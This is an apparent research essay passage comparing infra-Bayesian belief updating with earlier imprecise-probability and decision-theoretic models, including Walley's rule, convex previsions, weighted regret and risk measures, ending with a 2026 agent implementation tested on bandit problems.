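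The infra-Bayesian version also allows more choices of g without leaving its own class of models. Gilboa and Schmeidler worked with preferences that a Choquet integral represents. Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, reports their result that the updated preferences keep this form only if g takes the highest or lowest possible payoffs. Infradistributions have no such restriction. If yellow pays ½, for example, the updated value of a gamble on the urn is

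½r + min(b, ½).

A bet that pays ½ on black and a bet that pays 1 on black are both worth ½ here, and both are better than a certain payment of 0.1. Neither a Choquet integral nor a lower expectation over a credal set can reproduce these preferences. Both are homogeneous, so they could value the two bets equally only by giving both the value 0, and then the certain payment would be better. Both updated a-measures, ((½, 1), 0) and ((½, 0), ½), remain minimal even under the August completion.

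Gilboa and Schmeidler also define a maximum-likelihood rule for preferences based on a set of distributions. The rule keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those, as Pires explains in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002). In the urn, only μ_B gave "not yellow" probability 1, so the rule yields 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, as g = 1 does. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the maximum-likelihood and pessimistic rules coincide when both a set of distributions and a capacity represent the preferences.

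Without such a capacity, the two rules can differ. In the example of the fair coin and the independent bent coin that lands heads with unknown probability q, suppose we learn that the outcome was not the one where the fair coin lands tails and the bent coin lands heads. The probability of this observation is 1 − q/2, which is highest when q = 0. The maximum-likelihood rule selects that value, which implies that the bent coin certainly landed tails. The g = 1 update assigns a lower probability of only ½ to tails on the bent coin, because both coins could still have landed heads.

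### Dilation

An observation can make a probability less precise whichever way it turns out, which is called dilation. Before we toss the same two coins, the fair one has probability ½ of landing heads. Suppose we then learn only whether the coins match. If they match, the fair coin landed heads exactly when the bent coin did, so its conditional probability of heads is q. If they don't match, it is 1 − q. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, Walley's rule replaces the exact probability ½ with the interval [0, 1] after either answer.

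Under maximin, this can make us reverse a preference whichever answer we hear. A bet on the fair coin landing heads is initially worth ½, so we prefer it to a certain payment of 0.4. After either answer, the bet's updated lower prevision is 0, so we would exchange it for the payment. We can predict this before hearing the answer, and might prefer not to hear it.

Dilation persists if an infra-Bayesian agent uses a constant g. The coins match with probability ½ under every distribution, so the update gives all the conditional distributions the same scale term and adds the same constant to each. After normalisation, the update agrees with Walley's rule. Using its actual plan as g protects the agent. Suppose it learns that the coins match, and would have kept the bet on heads if they had not. The worst case for g is then q = 1, since the fair coin could not land heads without matching the bent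 one. This gives h⟨0, g⟩ = 0 and s = ½. After the update, the bet on heads is worth 1 and the payment is worth 0.4, so the agent keeps the bet.

By symmetry, the bet is also worth 1 if the coins don't match. Each value measures how the bet contributes to a plan in which the agent also holds the bet in the other branch. A value of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the fair coin's probability of heads has risen from ½ to 1.

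### Walley's defence of his rule

Walley justifies the generalised Bayes rule by coherence. If L(A) is positive, L(f|A) is the only updated price consistent with the person's existing prices. In the urn, a price of 0.2 for red after "not yellow" would be too low, because the person already accepts the called-off bet at 1/3. A price of ½ would be too high, because the called-off bet would then pay ½ on red, −½ on black and 0 on yellow, and its present lower prevision is −1/6.

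On this view, dilation reflects what the person knows. They have learned that the fair coin landed the same way as a coin they know nothing about. Pires also supports updating every distribution. She grants that keeping distributions that made the observation very unlikely can look extreme, but argues that a cautious person should not reject a distribution without being sure it is wrong.

Her main result characterises the rule by a condition on preferences. If, after learning A, a person is indifferent between f and a constant y, then beforehand they must be indifferent between y and a gamble that pays f on A and y elsewhere. In terms of lower previsions, L(f|A) is the number y for which

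L⟨f, y⟩ = y.

By constant additivity, this is the same equation as the generalised Bayes rule. So, unlike the infra-Bayesian update, Walley's rule in effect uses a different off-event payoff for each gamble, equal to that gamble's own updated price. For the urn, this payoff is 1/3 for the bet on red and 0 for the bet on black. Maximin then compares two values that assume different payoffs on yellow, although a real choice between red and black doesn't change the payoff on yellow.

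Walley's own preference relation avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between two plans. If the plans have the same payoffs outside A, their difference is 1_A(f − f′), whatever those payoffs are. When L(A) is positive, L(1_A(f − f′)) is positive exactly when L(f − f′|A) is, so observing A never creates, removes or reverses a strict preference between such plans. Red and black therefore remain unranked in both of Ellsberg's choices.

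Dilation can still remove a strict preference between plans that differ in both branches. Before the toss, a follower of Walley strictly prefers the bet on the fair coin to a payment of 0.4, but after either answer they rank neither option above the other. This is milder than the reversal under maximin because it doesn't require giving up the bet.

### Two remedies for maximin

Maximin, Ellsberg's choices and ordinary sets of distributions are hard to combine with dynamic consistency. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) use a version of Ellsberg's urn to explain why. In this version, the person learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, both problems leave the same choice between betting on the colour whose share of the urn is known and betting on the one whose share is unknown. Any updating rule that ignores what yellow would have paid must then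 give the same answer in both problems, so a person who follows it cannot carry out both of Ellsberg's plans, whatever probabilities the rule uses.

Epstein and Schneider's 2003 remedy is to require sets of distributions to be rectangular, which rules out Ellsberg's choices in such cases. As we saw, making the urn's credal set rectangular for this observation reverses the second of those choices. Picking red after the observation is then consistent with the plan, but only because that reversal changed the plan.

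Hanany and Klibanoff keep Ellsberg's choices and let updating depend on the decision problem. Their urn holds 120 balls, 40 of them in the known colour, and each of the other two colours has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. Conditioning every distribution on "not yellow" gives the known colour a probability between 4/9 and 4/7. Its lower probability is 4/9, compared with 3/7 for the other remaining colour, so maximin picks the known colour in both problems.

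They apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions. If yellow pays 0, they keep those that give the known colour a probability between 1/2 and 4/7, which supports betting on it. If yellow pays 1, they keep those that give it a probability between 4/9 and 1/2, which supports betting on the unknown colour. For Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, the same reasoning gives red a probability between 1/2 and 1 when yellow pays 0, and between 1/3 and 1/2 when yellow pays 1.

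Both ranges include a probability of exactly ½, but a single updated belief doesn't work for both problems in general. Hanany and Klibanoff show this by adding a third option to each problem, a payment of 19/36 if the ball is not yellow. This doesn't change the best plan in either problem. In the first problem, however, the bet on the known colour must still be at least as good as the payment after the observation, which requires a range of 19/36 to 4/7. The second problem requires 4/9 to 17/36. The two ranges no longer overlap, so the updated beliefs have to depend on the problem.

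The infra-Bayesian update also depends on what yellow would have paid, but not on which options are available on A or which one the agent had chosen. It preserves the ranking of every pair of plans that agree outside A. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the chosen plan remain optimal, and they show that maximin over sets of probability distributions cannot meet many stronger consistency requirements. In the urn where yellow pays ½, for example, no credal set ranks the two bets on black and the payment of 0.1 correctly, so preserving the full ranking requires more than a credal set. Infra-Bayesianism can preserve that ranking because its updated model may contain measures of different total mass and different constants.

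## What the constant term and upper completion add

In August 2020, Appel acknowledged that others had studied sets of distributions, and thought that convex analysis probably already contained the basic theorems about a-measures. Appel considered two things new: the extra data that each distribution carries, which makes a dynamically consistent update possible, and the link to reinforcement learning. In December, Appel identified the crisp infradistributions with the functionals of Walley and Peng, but gave no earlier counterparts for the homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive classes. Earlier work does contain a close counterpart to each of these.

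### Constants in convex previsions

The closest relative of the constant term dates from 2003, when Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, weakened Walley's coherence. Walley compares the price of a gamble with any package of other purchases, however large. Pelessoni and Vicig allow only packages whose stakes add up to 1. They call L a convex lower prevision if, for all gambles f₀, f₁, …, fₙ and all non-negative stakes s₁, …, sₙ that add up to 1,

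sup { Σ sᵢ[fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] − [f₀(ω) − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0.

"Convex" refers to the restriction on the stakes, although L is a concave function of gambles. A convex L with L(0) = 0 is called centred.

Their envelope theorem says that L is convex exactly when there is a set of linear previsions E, each with its own number α(E), such that

L(f) = min { E(f) + α(E) }.

L is centred exactly when the smallest α(E) is 0. If every α(E) is 0, this is Walley's envelope theorem again.

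The number α(E) is the constant term of an a-measure with λ = 1. For example, the C-additive infradistribution that (μ_B, 0) and (μ_Y, 0.2) generate for Ellsberg's urn has the value

r/3 + (2/3) × min(b, y + 0.3).

A bet that pays s on black is therefore worth (2/3) × min(s, 0.3). Its value rises to 0.2 at a stake of 0.3 and stays there for larger stakes. Walley would call these prices incoherent. Someone who pays up to 0.2 for a stake of 0.3 should pay at least 2 for a stake of 3, because ten of the small bets make up the large one. This argument fails under the convexity condition, because we can't use ten purchases to reprice one gamble.

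On a linear space of gambles that includes the constants, L is convex exactly when it is monotone and concave and satisfies L(f + c) = L(f) + c. On a finite set, the convex L with L(0) = 0 are the same as the C-additive infradistributions, because the Lipschitz condition then holds with K = 1. On infinite sets, the two classes differ in the same ways as coherent lower previsions and crisp infradistributions do.

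Kosoy and Appel's normalisation also has a precedent. Pelessoni and Vicig find it "at least weird" to give the constant 0 a price other than 0, and they correct this by subtracting L(0) from every price. Kosoy and Appel start with the same subtraction, then divide by h(1) − h(0), which changes nothing when every λ is 1.

This correction works where Walley's natural extension fails. The earlier prices of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 for bets on red, black and yellow made the natural extension infinite. Pelessoni and Vicig's convex natural extension limits the total stake to 1. The worst package is then a third of each bet, which loses 1/30 for certain, so the extension gives the constant 0 a price of 1/30. Subtracting 1/30 from each price leaves 11/30, 11/30 and 8/30, which add up to 1.

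The constants can have more than one meaning. Pelessoni and Vicig describe an assessor who asks several experts for expectations, subtracts an amount from the figures of any expert they distrust, and uses the lowest result. Suppose one expert reports μ_B and the other μ_Y, and the assessor subtracts 0.2 from the μ_Y figures. After centring, the a-measures are (μ_B, 0.2) and (μ_Y, 0), so the distrusted expert now sets the price more often. In the infra-Bayesian example, μ_Y has the larger constant and sets the price less often.

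Finance and economics use the same formula. A convex risk measure gives the amount of money one must add to a financial position f to make it acceptable, which is −L(f) for a convex lower prevision L. Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied proved an envelope theorem for these measures in 2002. One reason to drop homogeneity is that selling a large holding quickly can push its price down, so ten times as many shares can carry more than ten times the risk. In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini based a theory of choice on the same expression, with the constant as a penalty that depends on the distribution.

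### Updating a convex prevision

Convex previsions also have a conditional version, but it uses Walley's update. *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2016) characterises it by monotonicity, translation invariance, concavity and the generalised Bayes rule. The paper also finds that this rule holds even in a much weaker theory that compares only two gambles at a time.

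Adding constants to the distributions does not make this rule dynamically consistent. Take the C-additive example again, and suppose that yellow pays 0 and we learn that the ball is not yellow. A called-off bet on red at price μ is worth 1/3 − μ, so the updated price of red is 1/3. A called-off bet on black is worth

−μ/3 + (2/3) × min(1 − μ, 0.3),

which is zero at μ = 0.6.

| | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|
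| Before the draw | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| After the generalised Bayes rule | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| After the infra-Bayesian update with g = 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Someone who chooses the gamble with the higher value plans to bet on red, but switches to black after applying the generalised Bayes rule. The infra-Bayesian update preserves the original ranking. With a denominator of 1/3 + 0.2 = 8/15, it turns the two a-measures into ((0.625, 1.25), 0) and ((0.625, 0), 0.375). Their total masses are 1.875 and 0.625, so the result is no longer C-additive. An update of this kind has to change the scale terms as well as the constants.

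The infra-Bayesian update also preserves the correspondence between the set and the functional, because it acts on each a-measure separately and the worst-case values follow from the updated set. This correspondence is weaker for conditional convex previsions. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2009) points out that centred convexity shares many of the advantages of coherence in the conditional setting but has weaker envelope theorems.

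### Weights on distributions

Scale terms have precedents of their own. In 2009, the economists Alain Chateauneuf and José Heleno Faro proposed that a person has a degree of confidence φ(p), between 0 and 1, in each distribution p. The person values a gamble with non-negative payoffs by the lowest value of

E_p(f) / φ(p)

over the distributions whose confidence reaches some minimum level. Each p then acts as an a-measure with λ = 1/φ(p) and b = 0, so the model is a homogeneous infradistribution for non-negative payoffs. In the urn example with (μ_B, 0) and (2μ_Y, 0), the person has confidence 1 in μ_B and ½ in μ_Y.

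This gives total mass above 1 a meaning, which Appel had found hard to interpret. It also makes the update with g = 0 look strange, because after "not yellow" the person has the most confidence in μ_Y, under which the observation was less likely.

In a 2012 theory by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung, likelihood has the opposite effect. Each distribution has a weight, and the highest weight is 1. After an observation, the person multiplies each weight by the probability that the distribution gave the observation, then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1 again. An option's regret is how much less utility it gives than the best available option in the same outcome. For each distribution, the person multiplies each option's expected regret by the distribution's weight. They then choose the option whose highest weighted regret is lowest.

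If some available option pays 1 in every outcome, or if a different option does so in each, the regret of f is 1 − f. Minimising the highest value of λE(1 − f) is then the same as maximising the lowest value of

1 − λE(1 − f) = λE(f) + (1 − λ).

The right-hand side is the value of an a-measure with constant 1 − λ, so this is the worst-case rule for a cohomogeneous infradistribution. Updating with g = 1 also changes λ exactly as Halpern and Leung's update does. After "not yellow", the weights are 1 for μ_B and 1/3 for μ_Y. The highest weighted regrets are 2/3 for red and 1/3 for black, and subtracting them from 1 gives the infra-Bayesian values of 1/3 and 2/3. The two methods can still differ, because regret depends on which options are available.

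The homogeneous class fixes b at 0, and the cohomogeneous class fixes it at 1 − λ. In 2009, Nicole El Karoui and Claudia Ravanelli let b and λ vary separately in their study of the risk of future payments when the interest rate is uncertain. Their "cash-subadditive" risk measures use measures with a total mass of at most 1, each with its own penalty. The mass acts as a discount factor, which converts a future payment to its value today. With the sign reversed, every infradistribution with K = 1 on a finite set is a risk measure of this kind.

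| Earlier model | Scale term | Constant term | Infradistributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal sets | 1 | 0 | Crisp |
| Centred convex previsions | 1 | 0 or more | C-additive |
| Confidence in distributions | 1 or more | 0 | Homogeneous |
| Weighted regret, when the best payoff is always 1 | 1 or less | 1 − λ | Cohomogeneous |
| Cash-subadditive risk measures | 1 or less | 0 or more | K = 1 |

Before 2020, therefore, researchers had already gone beyond the crisp case in several ways and had attached extra data to distributions, which Halpern and Leung did partly for updating. Infradistributions have no fixed limit on λ and include all these classes. The infra-Bayesian update also turns every infradistribution into another infradistribution for any bounded continuous off-event utility g, provided that utility within the observed event affects the expected value. None of the earlier models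 listed here has this property.

### Why an update needs both numbers

The introductory post by Appel, who posts as Diffractor, gives an example in which only the constants matter. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and assigns no probability to either. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

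Saying "tails" after tails is right because it helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent also says "tails" after heads, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "heads" after heads, it expects 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" both times has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25, so the agent should plan to do that.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of ½, so their scale terms are equal and don't help the agent choose an answer. If the agent forgets about the tails branch, each answer is worth 0 in one of the environments, and it has no reason to prefer either. The constant term records what the tails branch contributed, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these contributions included, the worst cases are again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails".

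Conversely, updating a credal set can produce any infradistribution that finitely many a-measures generate. Let the a-measures be (mᵢ, bᵢ), with total masses λᵢ, and choose a small positive number s. Add one extra outcome eᵢ for each a-measure. Let the distribution pᵢ give the original outcomes the measure s mᵢ, and give eᵢ the remaining probability, 1 − sλᵢ. Finally, let eᵢ pay

s bᵢ / (1 − sλᵢ).

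The extra outcomes then contribute s bᵢ to the expected payoff under pᵢ. If s is small enough, the payoffs on these outcomes all lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent starts with the credal set that the pᵢ generate and learns that none of the extra outcomes happened. The infra-Bayesian update divides by s and turns each pᵢ into (mᵢ, bᵢ).

For instance, take the a-measures (μ_B, 0) and (½μ_Y, ½), and let s = ½. The first distribution gives half its probability to μ_B and half to an extra outcome that pays 0. The second gives a quarter of its probability to μ_Y and three quarters to an extra outcome that pays 1/3. Learning that neither extra outcome happened gives back the two a-measures.

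We can therefore read λ and b as a record of possibilities that the agent has since ruled out. This supports Kosoy and Appel's choice of a larger class, since an agent that discards its history needs somewhere to keep that record. But it also means that an agent can make the same choices with an ordinary credal set if it remembers the utility it would have received in the other branches.

### Relatives of upper completion

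A closed convex set of probability distributions doesn't need upper completion, because its lower prevision already determines it. If one distribution gave every bounded function at least as high an expectation as another did, this would hold for both f and −f, so the two distributions would be equal. This is no longer true with constant terms, because (μ, 1) and (μ, 0) are different, but (μ, 1) never has a lower value.

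The December version of upper completion is a standard construction in convex analysis. Apart from a change of sign, the lowest constant each measure can have is the convex conjugate of h. The completed set is the epigraph of this function, the set of points on or above its graph. Pelessoni and Vicig use the same set for convex previsions. They collect every pair (E, r) for which E(f) + r is at least L(f) for all f in the domain, and show that L is convex exactly when, for every such f, L(f) is the lowest value of E(f) + r over these pairs. If a pair belongs to the set, so does every pair with the same E and a larger r.

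Halpern and Leung use a construction similar to the August version. They represent a weighted distribution as a measure with total mass at most 1, and make the representation unique by including every smaller measure. In the corresponding cohomogeneous infradistribution, reducing the mass on an outcome by t raises the constant 1 − λ by t. The August completion is defined by the same transfer of mass from an outcome to the constant. Halpern and Leung's sets extend downwards to smaller measures because their rule uses the highest regret instead of the lowest value.

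Computer scientists needed upward completion to describe programs that both toss coins and make choices that nobody can predict. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan represent the possible results of such a program by a set of measures with total mass at most 1. The missing mass is the probability that the program never finishes, an outcome with payoff 0. Payoffs are never negative, so extra mass cannot lower an expectation, and McIver and Morgan therefore add every larger measure with total mass at most 1. Klaus Keimel and Gordon Plotkin proved that sets of this kind correspond to homogeneous, superadditive functionals, much as infradistributions correspond to concave ones.

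This work belongs to domain theory, the mathematics of partial information in computing. Appel used the theory in December 2020 to explain when a family of infradistributions has a supremum. Aryal and colleagues also point to a 2026 paper by Abbas Edalat, Pietro Di Gianantonio and Amin Farjudian, which uses domain theory to study how credal sets become more precise.

Walley's cone of almost-desirable gambles is also upward closed, but in the space of gambles, since it contains every gamble that pays at least as much as one of its members. The cone determines the lower prevision of f, which is the largest c for which f − c is in the cone.

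The set of gambles with non-negative value does not determine an infradistribution. This set is the same for the crisp example from (μ_B, 0) and (μ_Y, 0) and the homogeneous example from (μ_B, 0) and (2μ_Y, 0), because doubling an expectation doesn't change its sign. But a gamble that pays 1 on black and ½ on yellow has value 1/3 in the first and 2/3 in the second.

Walley's method takes the value of f to be the largest c for which f − c is in the cone. Adding a constant to f raises this c by the same constant, so the method always produces a C-additive functional and can recover h only if h is C-additive. For other infradistributions, we need to know, for every c and not just for c = 0, which gambles are worth at least c.

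### Do agents need the larger class?

Kosoy later credited the update rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler, and said the main novelty was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory. Kosoy also doubted that the rule was necessary for good guarantees in worlds too complex to compute, and thought that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice.

An agent can avoid updating by choosing a complete policy at the start. It evaluates each policy by its worst-case expected reward over whole histories and follows the best one. Later observations can't make it abandon that policy, because the policy already specifies what to do after each one. A-measures become useful when the agent wants to put off part of this calculation until it knows more.

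They also allow an agent to begin with beliefs that no credal set can express. Suppose utility is linear in money and someone can bet any amount x on a gamble f. With a crisp infradistribution and wealth w, the result is worth w + x h(f), so it is best to bet as much as possible or nothing. Kosoy gives an example where a moderate bet is better. There are two outcomes, 0 and 1, and the infradistribution comes from two a-measures with b = 0. One has mass 3 on outcome 0, and the other has mass 1 on outcome 1. Someone with half a dollar who bets x on outcome 1 at even odds gets the lower of

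3(½ − x) and ½ + x.

This is highest at x = ¼, where both are ¾.

In the same discussion, a reader asked what fact about the world could make such a set of a-measures correct. A credal set is correct if it contains the true distribution, but the a-measures in the example seemed only to rationalise a way of betting. Kosoy replied with the fuzzy-set reading described earlier, in which the promised utility varies with the true distribution. This gives the a-measures a meaning, but leaves open where an agent should get the numbers before it has observed anything.

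Recent learning results mostly don't use the constant term or upper completion. Kosoy's 2024 work on imprecise bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards, uses credal sets. For one family of bandit problems, Kosoy reported regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, or with the logarithm of that number when the best option is clearly ahead. Those results use an even narrower class than crisp infradistributions. Kosoy left open which class agents will eventually need, and thought cohomogeneous infradistributions might suit some other parts of the research programme better.

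The 2020 introduction now directs newcomers to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence by Brittany Gelb. The sequence's part on learning uses only credal sets, "for mathematical simplicity".

### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

Aryal and colleagues implemented the full update in 2026 for problems with finitely many outcomes. Their agent combines hypotheses by mixture and by infimum, and can nest these operations. At each step it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, follows the one with the highest value, and updates its a-measures on what it observes. It uses its own reward function over whole histories as the off-event utility g.

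With a single a-measure, the agent's choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits.

In their first test of Knightian uncertainty, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities at every step, so past rewards don't help predict later ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents here are each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some choose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. So would an agent that applied maximin to the credal set, because the choice depends only on the two lower probabilities.

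Their version of Newcomb's problem doesn't test the constant term either, because the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and so never updates its measures. One box always holds 1, and a second holds 10 if a predictor expects the agent to leave the first box. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the second box is worth 10α, and taking both is worth 11 − 10α. The agent correctly switches to taking only the second box when α exceeds 0.55.

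The earlier experiment with safe and risky worlds is the only one in which the agent learns under Knightian uncertainty. The agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives a reward more often. When 99% of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure of safety. Its regret at the 95th percentile was 144, compared with 960 for that Bayesian agent. Choosing arms by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random from current beliefs and acting on it, lowered the overconfident Bayesian's median regret by only about 2%.

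Aryal and colleagues compared their infra-Bayesian agent only with Bayesian ones. A credal-set agent could also leave the risky world without a probability, and under maximin it would value the first pull exactly as the infra-Bayesian agent does, because neither has updated yet. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of worst-case reasoning compared with using a bad prior, but it can't show whether the scale and constant terms contributed anything. One could check this by giving the same hypotheses to an agent that uses the generalised Bayes rule and to another that tracks λ but always sets b to 0. COPY and REVERSE HEADS would make a good first test, because after heads both agents would be indifferent between the two answers.
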